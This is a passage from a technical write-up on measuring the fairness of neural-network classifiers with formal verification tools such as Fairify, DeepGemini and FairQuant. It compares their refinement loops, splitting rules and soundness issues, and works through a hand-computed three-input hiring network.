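| German Credit, GC-4 | 10 | 99.00% certified in 4 minutes | 99.65% in 0.29 seconds |
| German Credit, GC-3 | 9 | 2.98% in 8 minutes | 58.44% in 6.77 seconds |
| Adult, AC-1 | 24 | 0.03% in 32 minutes | 90.68% in 3.23 seconds |
| COMPAS, compas-7 | 10,000 | out of memory | 97.59% in 101 seconds |

The exact solver doesn't account for all of these very large differences. Fairify divides the domain into a fixed set of regions in advance, whereas FairQuant splits regions only as needed. On GC-3, Fairify's solver gave a definite answer for 200 of 201 regions, finding a counterexample in 194 and proving only 6 fair, so the regions were too large for even a perfect solver to certify much. AC-1 better illustrates how slow the solver can be. The reported figures imply that Fairify settled about eight of its 16,000 regions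 before time ran out.

The COMPAS result is less impressive than the figure of 10,000 neurons suggests. In all seven COMPAS networks, each counterexample FairQuant found accounts for 0.16% of the domain, which implies that the domain has only about 625 cases. Running the network on every case would give the exact score without verification. The result does show that FairQuant's bounds remain usable on large networks, at least on very small regions.

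### Robustness with a tolerance

The robustness score that Zhao and colleagues define needs a different link between the copies. Each copy gets its own full set of inputs, $x$ and $x'$, so there are $2n$ inputs in total. For a region $R$ of a domain $X$, the solver looks for a pair with

$$x \in R, \qquad x' \in X, \qquad |x_i - x'_i| \le \epsilon_i \text{ for every } i, \qquad f(x) \ne f(x')$$

The second input must lie in the domain but may be outside the region, which is essential for soundness. Suppose the cut-off is an income of 50, the tolerance is 1, and the region runs from 49.2 to 49.8. Everyone in the region is refused, so a query that confined both inputs to it would find no counterexample and certify the region. But an applicant on 49.5 is within the tolerance of somebody on 50.2, who is approved, and so fails the robustness test, as does every other applicant in the region. If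 a tool made this mistake, its score would climb towards 100% as the regions got smaller, even though the true score on incomes from 0 to 100 is 98%.

Some solvers require each input to have its own fixed range, so that the inputs form a box, and can't take constraints that link two inputs. For these solvers, one can add a layer that computes $x' = x + \delta$, with each $\delta_i$ between $-\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_i$. The inputs are then $x$ and $\delta$, which form a box. Near the edge of the domain, $x'$ may fall outside it, which can cause a spurious counterexample but not a false proof.

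One could adapt FairQuant's interval test by computing the second interval over the region widened by $\epsilon_i$ on each side. For incomes from 51.5 to 60, the second interval would be computed over 50.5 to 61, and both intervals would show approval throughout. This version also compares some people who differ by more than the tolerance, so it is sound but less precise on wide regions.

With two classes, the confidence exceeds the threshold $\kappa$ exactly when $|d| > \ln\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}$, so a threshold of 0.75 means that $|d|$ must be above about 1.1. The solver therefore searches for $d > 1.1$ with $d' \le 0$, and for $d < -1.1$ with $d' > 0$, without having to model the softmax function. The gap between 0 and 1.1 also removes the problem with ties. With three or more classes, the threshold no longer reduces to a single linear constraint.

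### What the 2026 competition shows about current solvers

Until recently, the competition's standard query format allowed only one network with one input and one output. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, report that people worked around this by merging networks into one file before verification, much as Kim and colleagues did. A solver then can't reuse bounds from one copy for the other, and it checks a file that nobody deploys. The new format lets the user declare a second network as "equal to" the first and write constraints that link their inputs. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency drastically, though they don't measure the gain.

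The 2026 competition was the first to use the new format, and it included two sets of queries about pairs of networks. Both used the aircraft collision-avoidance networks from *Reluplex*, which have five inputs. One set compared networks with the same structure but different weights. With a time limit of about 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN settled all 50 queries (46 proofs and 4 counterexamples), PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. The other set tested monotonicity, for which the format's designers suggest using two copies of one network. Four tools settled all 50 of those queries, but every answer was a counterexample, so the set doesn't show how well the tools can prove monotonicity. Ladner and colleagues had not yet obtained descriptions of either set when they published, so it is hard to judge how large the input regions were.

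None of the competition's 30 benchmarks measures fairness. A set of 12 control problems comes closest in one respect, because they require a proof over the whole state space rather than around one data point. Three tools solved all 12, but these problems have only two to six inputs, compared with 13 for the Adult networks and 20 for German Credit.

The results weaken the case against exact solving. Ten years ago, the 186 standard single-network queries on the collision-avoidance networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all of them within a limit of 116 seconds. Marabou didn't compete, but DeepGemini could use a newer solver in its place because the two-copy theorem doesn't depend on Marabou. Vibecheck, built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came a close second to α,β-CROWN overall.

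None of the tools can yet settle every query about harder networks. The best tool settled 63.3% of 60 robustness queries about image classifiers, which were chosen partly because α,β-CROWN had previously failed to settle some of them in 1,000 seconds. Wrong answers are also a concern, because a false proof would raise a fairness score without anybody noticing. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result and Vibecheck had none.

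A fairness measurement also needs an answer for every region, whereas each competition query is a separate problem. α,β-CROWN took around two seconds for many of the single-network proofs. At that rate, checking Fairify's 16,000 Adult regions one after another would take nearly nine hours, even if none of them had to be split.

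## The measuring loop, step by step

A two-copy query or an interval test gives a verdict on a single region. To compute a score from these verdicts, the tools run the test in a loop. The loop's design determines what happens after each verdict, where to split an undecided region, which region to test next, and when to stop.

### The generic loop

Zhao and colleagues wrote out what they saw as the common core of DeepGemini and FairQuant as an algorithm called CegarQuant. They needed a baseline for their work on tree ensembles, but the algorithm suits any classifier for which some tool can search a region for counterexamples:

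```
proven = 0
queue  = [the whole domain X]
while time remains:
    R = take the region at the front of the queue
    search R for a counterexample
    if there is one:
        cut R in two and put both parts at the back of the queue
    else:
        proven = proven + size(R) / size(X)
return proven
```

The regions never overlap, so the loop can add their shares. It never splits a region on the protected attribute, because each comparison needs all of that attribute's values.

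Take the earlier network with cut-offs of 45 for men and 55 for women, which has a true fairness score of 90% on incomes from 0 to 100. If every cut halves a region, an exact query gives these results, where a region's depth is the number of cuts that produced it:

| Depth | Queries | Regions proven fair | Score so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | none | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | none | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 0 to 25, 75 to 100 | 50% |
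| 3 | 4 | 25 to 37.5, 62.5 to 75 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 37.5 to 43.75, 56.25 to 62.5 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 4 | none | 87.5% |
| 6 | 8 | none | 87.5% |
| 7 | 16 | 43.75 to 44.53, 55.47 to 56.25 | 89.06% |

At depth 7, twelve of the sixteen queries concern regions where every applicant fails. The loop cannot record that a region is unfair throughout, so it keeps halving these regions.

The pseudocode also has only two branches, but solvers sometimes return "unknown". If an implementation handled "unknown" in the "else" branch, it would count unproven regions as fair, and the score would no longer be sound.

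### DeepGemini's version

DeepGemini builds the two-copy network once, then runs the loop. If the solver proves a region fair, DeepGemini adds the region to the proven set. If the solver returns a counterexample, DeepGemini stores it and cuts the region. If the solver returns "unknown", DeepGemini cuts the region without storing anything. It outputs the score and the list of discriminatory samples.

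The loop ends when time runs out or the score reaches 100%. A network with continuous inputs and any unfair region of non-zero size cannot reach 100%, so for most networks DeepGemini uses its whole time budget. Xie and colleagues point out that the user can stop at any time and keep the current score, since it never exceeds the true one. They also suggest that a bank could require a score above 95%. Such a bank could stop the run as soon as the score passed that threshold.

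The published algorithm could skip many queries by reusing its stored counterexamples. When DeepGemini cuts a region, the old counterexample still lies in one of the two halves, so that half can't be fair throughout. The loop could cut that half again without querying it, but the pseudocode puts both halves in the queue and queries each one. In the income example, 21 of the 43 queries could be skipped this way.

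### FairQuant's version and its depth limits

FairQuant replaces the solver with its interval test and keeps three running totals: the certified, falsified and undecided shares. At the start the whole domain is undecided. FairQuant then repeats these steps:

1. Take the most recently added region and compute output bounds for each protected group.
2. If the bounds prove the region fair throughout, move its share from undecided to certified. If they prove it unfair throughout, move its share to falsified.
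3. If neither holds and the region is already at depth 20, leave it undecided for good.
4. If it is at depth 15 or more, run the network on up to ten randomly chosen applicants from the region and on their counterparts. If any pair gets different decisions, count a counterexample and leave the region undecided for good.
5. In all other cases, cut the region in two and add both halves to the list.

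On the income example, FairQuant reaches depth 7 after 27 tests, compared with 43 queries for the generic loop. It certifies the same 89.06% of the domain and also proves 9.375% unfair, leaving less than 2% undecided. The saving comes entirely from the "unfair throughout" verdict, which removes the middle of the unfair band from the loop at depths 5 and 6.

The depth limits guarantee that FairQuant finishes. If each split halves a region, a region at depth 15 is 1/32,768 of the domain and one at depth 20 is about a millionth. In Kim and colleagues' tests, FairQuant never needed more than about eight of its 30 minutes, so the time limit didn't lower its scores. On one Adult network, AC-5, it stopped after four minutes with 80.87% of the domain undecided. Kim and colleagues attribute such results to the two depth settings, which they kept the same for all 32 networks, and say that raising them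 would improve the scores.

A depth of 20 is also shallow for the Adult networks, which have 12 unprotected attributes, because it allows fewer than two cuts per attribute on average.

Whether the sampling step stops a region depends on how much of the region is unfair. If a share $p$ of its applicants fail the fairness test, ten random samples include at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

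This is about 10% when $p$ is 1%, 65% when $p$ is 10%, and 99.9% when $p$ is 50%. FairQuant therefore tends to abandon regions with a large unfair part and keep cutting regions with a small unfair part. That is reasonable, since nearly fair regions have the most left to certify. But it can abandon a region that is half fair and half unfair, where one more cut might have settled most of both halves.

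The published counts give some idea of what the undecided share contains. In AC-5, FairQuant left 80.87% of the domain undecided and found 71,012 counterexamples, each of which ended the cutting of one region. If the halving was roughly even, at most about 26,500 regions of depth 15 fit into that share, so most of the counterexamples must have come from smaller regions. FairQuant reached those smaller regions only because ten samples from a larger one had all been fair, so unfair applicants are probably a minority in much of the undecided share. In the German Credit network GC-5, FairQuant left 0.19% of the domain undecided and found only nine counterexamples. Nine regions of depth 15 would cover about 0.03%, so most of the undecided share had probably reached depth 20 without any sample failing.

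### Whether this is CEGAR or branch and bound

Zhao and colleagues describe both tools as built on the core idea of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and Xie and colleagues call their own loop "counterexample guided fairness analysis". In the original loop, though, counterexamples had a different job:

| Loop | Source of the counterexample | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original CEGAR | The abstract model, so it may be spurious | If real, report it and stop. If spurious, split the group of states that caused it |
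| DeepGemini | The solver, on the two-copy network | Store it, cut the region and continue |
| FairQuant | Random sampling from depth 15 | Count it, stop cutting and leave the region undecided |

Unlike the loop by Clarke and colleagues, DeepGemini with an exact solver has no spurious counterexamples to remove. Its counterexamples are real, and no amount of cutting gets rid of them. They tell the loop that a region needs cutting, but not where to cut it: in the pseudocode, the rule that chooses the attribute receives the region and not the counterexample. (Xie and colleagues' overview diagram does pass the counterexample to the refinement stage.)

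FairQuant differs from the original counterexample-guided abstraction refinement in another way. Its intervals are an abstraction, and it refines them by splitting regions, since smaller regions give more precise intervals. But it splits a region because the bounds are inconclusive, not because it has found a counterexample, and it stops when it finds one.

Branch and bound describes both loops better. FairQuant follows Bunel and colleagues' procedure, except that it adds up the size of the regions it discards. It takes its interval analysis from ReluVal, which *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of neural-network certification, also classes as branch and bound.

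The two traditions overlap so much that calling a tool CEGAR doesn't settle any technical question. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary branch-and-bound verifier that tests each counterexample on the real network, splits the problem if the counterexample is spurious and stops if it is real. That is closer to the original CEGAR loop than either fairness tool is. The best argument for using the name here relies on a looser reading, which treats each region as an abstract state carrying the claim "everyone here is treated fairly" and each counterexample as a refutation that forces a finer division. DeepGemini fits that reading, but in FairQuant the counterexample still does the opposite of what the name suggests.

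### Choosing where to cut

Any rule for cutting gives a sound score, because the loop counts a region only after proving it fair. The rule affects how quickly the score rises, and a bad one can keep it from rising at all. DeepGemini offers four:

- The random rule picks any unprotected attribute and halves its interval.
- The saliency-map rule borrows a technique for attacking classifiers. It ranks the inputs by how much changing each one would help an attacker to change the prediction, and halves the top-ranked one.
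- The important-neuron rule finds the hidden unit that contributes most to the decision, computes how strongly each input affects that unit, and halves the input with the largest effect.
- The ε-greedy rule combines two others. It uses one with probability $\varepsilon$ and the other the rest of the time. Xie and colleagues mainly tested mixtures of the random rule with each of the two informed ones.

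FairQuant computes a smear value for each attribute by multiplying its gradient (how fast the output changes as the attribute changes) by the width of its interval in the region. It then halves the interval of the attribute with the largest smear value. To get the gradients, FairQuant records during the interval test whether each ReLU unit is always active, always inactive or unstable in the region, and then works backwards through the network. It computes the gradients once for each protected group and averages them. As written, if an attribute raises women's scores and lowers men's, its gradients could cancel out in the average, even though such attributes matter for fairness. Averaging the absolute values of the gradients would avoid this.

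Without the width, the loop can keep cutting the same attribute. Suppose income $i$ and debt $b$ each run from 0 to 1, and a network approves men when $3i - 2b > 0.5$ and women when $3i - 2b > 0.6$. The true fairness score is 96.7%. A rule based only on gradients always cuts income, since 3 is larger than 2, so even the thinnest slice contains every level of debt. For any income between about 0.17 and 0.87, some level of debt puts the applicant in the unfair band, so the loop can never certify those slices and the score stays below 30%. Smear values, which include the width, start at 3 for income and 2 for debt. After one cut, income's value falls to 1.5, so the next cut goes to debt, and the cuts continue to alternate between the two attributes.

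DeepGemini's two informed rules, as Xie and colleagues describe them, ignore the width. Gradients in real networks vary from region to region, so the rules won't necessarily get stuck this badly, but repeated cuts along a few attributes could be one reason for their uneven results.

Xie and colleagues compared the rules on networks with four hidden layers of 15 neurons each, with 1,800 seconds per run. They used German Credit data with age protected and COMPAS data with race protected, each in a "fair" version and a deliberately biased one. No rule was best overall. The random rule sometimes outperformed the others on the fair German Credit data and was among the best on the fair COMPAS data. The researchers recommend trying it first, because it has no settings to tune, and switching to a tuned ε-greedy rule if the score is too low. With only one network size and two datasets, the results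 are weak evidence that informed rules are useless in general, but they do suggest that these particular ones don't reliably justify their extra computation.

In a separate comparison, the ε-greedy mixtures were tested against Libra, an earlier fairness certifier, on COMPAS networks with five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. The mixture of saliency maps and random cuts certified 51.48% of the domain on average in half an hour. Libra certified 26.79%, having spent most of its time on a preliminary analysis of activation patterns.

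Other verifiers use rules that DeepGemini's comparison left out. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes one from Bunel and colleagues that looks one step ahead. It quickly estimates the output bounds that would result from cutting each input, then picks the input with the best result. For an Adult network, a fairness version would need 48 estimates per cut, one for each combination of 12 attributes, two halves and two genders. That would take too long to be worthwhile in FairQuant, where the test itself is fast, but would add relatively little time in DeepGemini, where a single solver query can take minutes.

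A much simpler option is to cut the widest side. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) does this for every box in its current cover of the input space, at a random point along that side. The rule can't leave an attribute uncut forever, but it depends on the units. Income in pounds would look wider than age in years, so the attributes need a common scale first. The smear value doesn't have this problem, because changing an attribute's units changes its gradient and its width in opposite directions.

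For tree ensembles, Zhao and colleagues could do better than halving. Each decision in a tree compares one attribute with a fixed threshold, so one variant of CegarQuant picks a decision at random and cuts the region at its threshold, where the model's output can change. A ReLU network has no such list of thresholds on single inputs, and halving will usually miss its boundaries.

### Which region to test next

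DeepGemini takes regions in the order they joined the queue, so that none waits too long. It therefore finishes all the regions at one depth before starting on the next. If every cut splits a region exactly in half, this is the same as always taking the largest region first, because larger regions join the queue before smaller ones.

The two orders differ when cuts are uneven. BoxQTE, Zhao and colleagues' tool for tree ensembles, works through boxes of very different sizes, largest first. This barely shortened full runs, which averaged 129 seconds instead of 135, but it made a big difference to interrupted runs. In one example, after 250 seconds, BoxQTE had narrowed the score to a range of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 60.5 points when it ignored size.

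FairQuant uses a stack, which returns the newest region first. On the income example, if the upper half comes off the stack first, FairQuant explores incomes above 50 down to the depth limit before it tests anything below 50. A user who stopped it early would have detailed results for the upper half and none for the lower. This did no harm in the published experiments because every run finished, and a finished run visits the same regions in any order, apart from random variation in the sampling. A stack also needs little memory. With a depth limit of 20, it never holds more than 21 regions, whereas a queue can hold hundreds of thousands.

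The order of subproblems matters more in ordinary verification, where one real counterexample ends the run. Zhang and colleagues built a verifier, Oliva, that starts with the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample, based on how often it has already split them and how badly their bounds violate the property. On 690 problems about image classifiers, this made verification up to 25 times faster on one dataset and up to 80 times faster on another. The gain comes mostly from networks that violate the property. A measuring loop continues after a counterexample, so it would not gain a comparable speedup. If it might run out of time, it should instead start with large regions that look easy to prove.

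The order in which regions are processed matters less when several can be processed at once. No region's verdict depends on another's, so Zhao and colleagues let CegarQuant process up to 17 tasks in parallel.

### Fairify's fixed partition

Fairify divides the inputs into regions before it tests anything, and it has no refinement loop. The user chooses a maximum width, and Fairify splits the range of every wider attribute into intervals of about that width. With a width of 10, weekly working hours from 1 to 100 become ten intervals. Each region combines one interval from each attribute. One Adult region, for instance, contains people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week, with similar limits on other attributes. The default widths produce 16,000 regions for Adult but only 510 for Bank Marketing. If the fairness definition gives an attribute a tolerance, Fairify leaves that attribute's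 range whole, because comparing applicants only with others in their own region would be unsound.

Small regions let Fairify shrink the network, because many ReLU units are always inactive within a narrow range of inputs and can't affect the decision. Fairify finds some of these units with interval arithmetic, then checks the rest one at a time with a solver, using only the bounds on the previous layer. It deletes the inactive units and sends a two-copy query about the smaller network to Z3, a general-purpose solver. For one region of the Adult network AC-3, pruning removed 86% of the neurons, and Z3 found a counterexample in about 21 seconds. Biswas reports that Z3 without these steps settled only one of 25 networks, even with 30 hours for each. Dividing the domain without shrinking the network did no better.

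If Z3 does not return an answer within 100 seconds, Fairify deletes further units that never became active in 1,000 simulated inputs and whose values look small enough to ignore. A proof found after this step applies to the reduced network, whose output may occasionally differ from the original's. Biswas proposes deploying the reduced network instead. Anyone measuring the original network has to leave regions proved this way out of the score.

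Fairify shuffles its regions so that a short run covers different parts of the domain, and it continues after finding a counterexample. On AC-9, an Adult network with 12 hidden neurons, it settled 741 of the 16,000 regions in 30 minutes, proving 342 fair and finding counterexamples in 399. The regions proven fair are about 2% of the total. But because the order was random, the 741 are a random sample, and they suggest, though they don't prove, that roughly 46% of all the regions are fair throughout.

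Fairify's fixed partition avoids the hardest queries by keeping each one narrow from the start. DeepGemini's first query, by contrast, covers the whole domain, involves the most unstable units and will almost certainly return a counterexample. But the fixed partition also rules out certifying large regions with little computation. In the income example, the adaptive loop certified half the domain with two successful queries, whereas certifying half of Fairify's Adult regions takes 8,000.

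Fairify also never returns to a region that contains a counterexample, so it can't find which part of that region is fair. The user has to choose a smaller maximum width and start again. Biswas did this for the six networks on which the first run found neither a counterexample nor a full proof. The second run reduced the maximum width from 100 to 10 for Bank Marketing and German Credit and from 10 to 6 for Adult, and doubled the time limits. It found counterexamples in three of the six networks.

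## A worked example with a three-input hiring network

Kim and colleagues explain FairQuant with an invented hiring network with only 60 possible applicants. They follow the refinement loop through two cuts of the input domain and stop with 60% of the domain certified. The network is small enough that we can finish the run by hand and compare the result with the exact score.

### The network

The inputs are an interview score $x_1$ from 1 to 5, gender $x_2$ (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and years of experience $x_3$ from 0 to 5, all whole numbers. There are two hidden units and one output:

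$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1.2x_3)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\ -0.2x_1 + 0.7x_2 + 0.4x_3)$$
$$o = 0.2h_1 - h_2$$

The network accepts an applicant if $o$ is above 0. Score and experience have 5 × 6 = 30 combinations, so there are 30 pairs to compare, each with one woman and one man.

The weights already show what is wrong with this network. Being male adds 0.1 to the output through $h_1$ and, if $h_2$ is active, subtracts 0.7 through $h_2$. The net loss is 0.6, which is exactly what one interview point is worth when $h_2$ is active (0.4 through $h_1$ and 0.2 through $h_2$). So where $h_2$ is active, a man needs one more point than a woman with the same experience. With a score of 1 and three years of experience, for example, a woman gets 0.12 and the network accepts her, while a man gets −0.48. (The conference slides by Kim and colleagues have these two labels the wrong way round.)

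### Bounds for the whole domain

The total entering $h_1$ runs from 2 to 16 for women and from 2.5 to 16.5 for men. It is always positive, so $h_1$ needs no abstraction. The total entering $h_2$ runs from −1 to 1.8 for women and from −0.3 to 2.5 for men, so it can be negative or positive for both groups.

For such units the example uses a relaxation from Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. It has the same upper line as Ehlers's triangle, but replaces the two lower constraints with a single line parallel to the upper one. If the total $c$ lies between $l$ and $u$, then

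$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,c \ \le\ \max(0, c)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(c - l)$$

For women the slope is 1.8/2.8, or about 0.643. For men it is 2.5/2.8, or about 0.893. Substituting these lines for $h_2$ gives bounds on the output that are still linear in score and experience:

$$\text{women: } \ 0.529x_1 - 0.017x_3 - 0.643 \ \le\ o\ \le\ 0.529x_1 - 0.017x_3$$
$$\text{men: } \ 0.579x_1 - 0.117x_3 - 0.793 \ \le\ o\ \le\ 0.579x_1 - 0.117x_3 - 0.525$$

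All four expressions are smallest at a score of 1 with five years of experience, and largest at a score of 5 with none. The resulting intervals are [−0.2, 2.64] for women and [−0.8, 2.368] for men. Both contain zero, so the verdict is "undecided".

A tighter abstraction wouldn't have helped here because the lower ends are already exact. A woman with a score of 1 and five years of experience gets −0.2, and a man gets −0.8. The domain contains both accepted and rejected applicants, and only a smaller region can separate them.

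The relaxation does make a difference after the first cut. ReluVal, the older verifier on which FairQuant builds, bounds an unstable unit's output by the constants 0 and $u$, which discards its dependence on the inputs. On the region with scores of 4 and 5, those constants would give men a lower bound of −0.2 and leave the region undecided, while the parallel lines give a lower bound of 1.0.

### The first two cuts

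An extra interview point raises the output by 0.4 if $h_2$ is inactive and by 0.6 if it is active. An extra year of experience changes it by 0.24 or −0.16. The smear values are $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$ for score and $0.24 \times 5 = 1.2$ for experience, so FairQuant splits the score's range.

The table shows the rest of the run. Kim and colleagues give the bounds for the first two rows and end their example with scores 1 and 2 still undecided. The remaining bounds follow from the same formulas.

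| Scores | Experience | Women's bounds | Men's bounds | Verdict | Certified so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | 0 to 5 | [−0.2, 2.64] | [−0.8, 2.368] | undecided | 0% |
| 4 and 5 | 0 to 5 | [1.49, 2.65] | [1.0, 2.36] | fair | 40% |
| 1 to 3 | 0 to 5 | [−0.2, 1.65] | [−0.8, 1.2] | undecided | 40% |
| 3 | 0 to 5 | [1.0, 1.62] | [0.4, 1.2] | fair | 60% |
| 1 and 2 | 0 to 5 | [−0.2, 1.13] | [−0.8, 0.6] | undecided | 60% |
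| 2 | 0 to 2 | [0.8, 1.08] | [0.28, 0.6] | fair | 70% |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | [0.4, 0.72] | [−0.2, 0.12] | undecided | 70% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | [0.28, 0.55] | [−0.32, 0] | undecided | 70% |
| 1 | 3 to 5 | [−0.2, 0.12] | [−0.8, −0.48] | undecided | 70% |

Scores 4 and 5 account for 12 of the 30 pairs, hence 40%, and score 3 adds six more pairs.

The table skips a step between the fifth row and the last four because the published rule is ambiguous at that point. A gradient over a region is an interval, and FairQuant's pseudocode doesn't specify which end to use. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced ReluVal, uses the largest absolute value in its text but the upper end in its pseudocode. Both choices lead to the same cuts in the earlier steps. On scores 1 and 2, the averaged gradient for experience runs from −0.16 to 0.04. The absolute value gives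 experience $0.16 \times 5 = 0.8$ against 0.6 for score, so the loop cuts experience. The upper end gives experience $0.04 \times 5 = 0.2$, so the loop cuts score.

Both orders lead to the same four regions after one more round of cuts, but the upper-end version fails soon after. When the score is 1 and experience is three to five years, extra experience always lowers the output, so the rule gives experience a negative value. It then picks score, which can't be cut because it has only one value left. The absolute value avoids this problem, and the rest of the example uses it.

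### The last twelve pairs

Running the network on every applicant gives the exact answer. Everybody with a score of 3 or more gets at least 0.4, so those 18 pairs are fair. These are the outputs for the other twelve:

| Experience | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score 1, woman | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Score 1, man | 0 | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.64 | −0.80 |
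| Score 2, woman | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Score 2, man | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.20 |

At a score of 1, the network accepts women with up to three years of experience and rejects every man, which makes four unfair pairs. At a score of 2, it accepts every woman but rejects men with four or five years, which makes two more. Of the 30 pairs, 24 are fair, so the fairness score is 80%.

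FairQuant splits the three undecided regions at the bottom of the earlier table into single pairs, which lets it certify the same 24 pairs (80% of the domain). It also proves five pairs (16.7%) unfair and leaves one (3.3%) undecided.

The loop tests 23 regions, which takes 46 passes through the network. Checking every applicant individually would take 60 ordinary passes, so the loop saves little on a domain this small.

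### The pair on the threshold

The undecided pair has a score of 1 and no experience. The network outputs 0.4 for the woman and exactly 0 for the man. Since it accepts only outputs above 0, it accepts her and rejects him, so the pair is unfair. But FairQuant classifies a group as rejected only if its upper bound is strictly below 0, so none of its four definite verdicts applies. Cutting the region further can't help, because it contains only this pair.

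The tie also slows the rest of the run. For a score of 1 with zero to two years of experience, the network accepts every woman and rejects every man, so FairQuant should be able to prove the region unfair in one test. The men's upper bound of 0 prevents this, and the loop runs four more tests to prove two of the three pairs unfair. Changing the condition from "below 0" to "at most 0" would fix the problem, at least in exact arithmetic.

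Other tools' conditions treat the tie differently. If we give the rejected class a constant score of 0, this man's two class scores are equal, so the formula by Xie and colleagues correctly counts the pair as unfair. Zhao and colleagues define a counterexample as a pair with one output strictly above zero and the other strictly below. This pair doesn't meet their condition, so a loop that used it would certify 25 pairs, or 83.3%. That is higher than the true score, so the result would no longer be sound. Exact ties may be rare in the tree ensembles for which they wrote the condition, but a single tie could affect a whole box of inputs, because all inputs in a box share the same output.

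Even the true score depends on how the computer rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that floating-point results vary with the precision of the numbers and the order of the operations. The man's output is 0.5 − 0.5, where the second 0.5 is the sum −0.2 + 0.7. In double precision that sum falls just below 0.5, so his output is about $6 \times 10^{-17}$ and the network accepts him. A simple script that checks all the pairs in double precision will therefore find 25 fair ones. In single precision, with rounding after every operation, the sum is exactly 0.5 and the network rejects him.

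ReluVal guards against rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The man's interval would then probably extend slightly below and above 0, so the pair would stay undecided even with the "at most 0" condition. That verdict seems right when the deployed network's arithmetic is unknown.

### Real-valued scores and experience

Now suppose that interview scores and years of experience can be fractional, such as a score of 2.7. The domain becomes a rectangle with an area of 4 × 5 = 20.

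If $h_2$ is inactive, the output is always positive. If it is active, the output is $0.6x_1 - 0.16x_3$ for a woman and $0.6(x_1 - 1) - 0.16x_3$ for a man. So the network accepts

$$\text{women when } x_3 < 3.75x_1, \qquad \text{men when } x_3 < 3.75(x_1 - 1)$$

The unfair applicants lie between these two parallel lines. At a given experience, the band is one interview point wide, but the domain starts at a score of 1, which cuts off part of it. Up to 3.75 years of experience, the part inside the domain has a width of $x_3/3.75$. Beyond that it has its full width of 1. The unfair area is therefore

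$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3.75 \times 1 \;+\; 1.25 \times 1 \;=\; 3.125$$

That is 15.625% of the domain, so the fairness score is 84.375%.

Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2023) measure such areas directly in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models Using Formal Verification*. They divide the inputs into polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes, so that everyone in a polytope gets the same decision. One of their measures, the volumetric symmetric difference, is the volume of inputs that the network accepts for one group but not the other. Here that region is a four-sided shape with slanted edges.

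FairQuant's boxes have only horizontal and vertical sides, so any finite number of them leaves some area next to those slanted lines uncovered. The first cut, at a score of 3, certifies the upper half of the domain. After five rounds of cuts and 25 tests, the loop has certified 71.875% of the domain, proved no region unfair, and left nine boxes undecided. Six of the nine cross one of the lines. The other three only touch a line at a corner, where the output is exactly 0, so the strict test can't decide them. Cutting these three again isolates the corner in an ever smaller box, but the boxes that cross a line keep producing smaller boxes that also cross it.

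The choice between absolute value and upper end now affects the final score too. Once a box lies entirely above 2.5 years of experience, extra experience lowers the output for both groups, so the upper-end rule splits the box only along score. However thin the slices get, those between scores of 1.67 and 2.33 still cross the men's line and those below 1.33 still cross the women's line, so at least an eighth of the domain would stay undecided at any depth.

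The slanted edges prevent boxes from fitting the unfair part exactly only if both attributes are continuous. If scores are whole numbers and only experience is continuous, each score has its own cut-off on experience, and boxes fit exactly. The unfair part covers 3.75 of the five years at a score of 1 and 1.25 years at a score of 2. That is 5 years out of a total of 25 across all scores, so the fairness score is again 80%.

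### Counting and volume

The same weights and the same input ranges give 80% for whole numbers and 84.375% for real ones. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), which studies how to count the inputs that violate a property, assumes discrete inputs without loss of generality. The two scores do agree closely if the grid is fine enough:

| Step between values | Pairs | Fairness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
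| 1 | 30 | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 99 | 81.8% |
| 0.1 | 2,091 | 83.8% |
| continuous | infinitely many | 84.4% |

The coarse grid gives a lower fairness score because much of the unfair band lies near the edge of the domain, at input scores close to 1. An input score of 1 is one of five whole-number scores, so the grid gives it a fifth of the weight. On the continuous scale, the scores that round to 1 (from 1 to 1.5) make up only an eighth of the range.

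The gap can be much larger for a single region. Scores 4 and 5 contain 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%, while the continuous region from 4 to 5 covers an area of 5 out of 20, or 25%. Kim and colleagues use 40% in their example, but their pseudocode multiplies the widths of the intervals, which gives 25%. A score of 3 alone has zero width, so the pseudocode would add nothing for it, although it makes up 20% in the example. Applied literally to the whole-number run, the pseudocode would end with 25% certified, even though the loop had proved 24 of the 30 pairs fair.

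For whole-number attributes, the formula should count the values in each interval by adding one to the difference between its ends, which gives $(5 - 4 + 1) \times (5 - 0 + 1) = 12$. The 0.16% share per counterexample in the COMPAS results suggests that the actual tool does something like this, since halving continuous intervals would give shares such as 1/512 (0.195%) or 1/1,024 (0.098%).

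## Why the result is a lower bound, and when an upper bound is available

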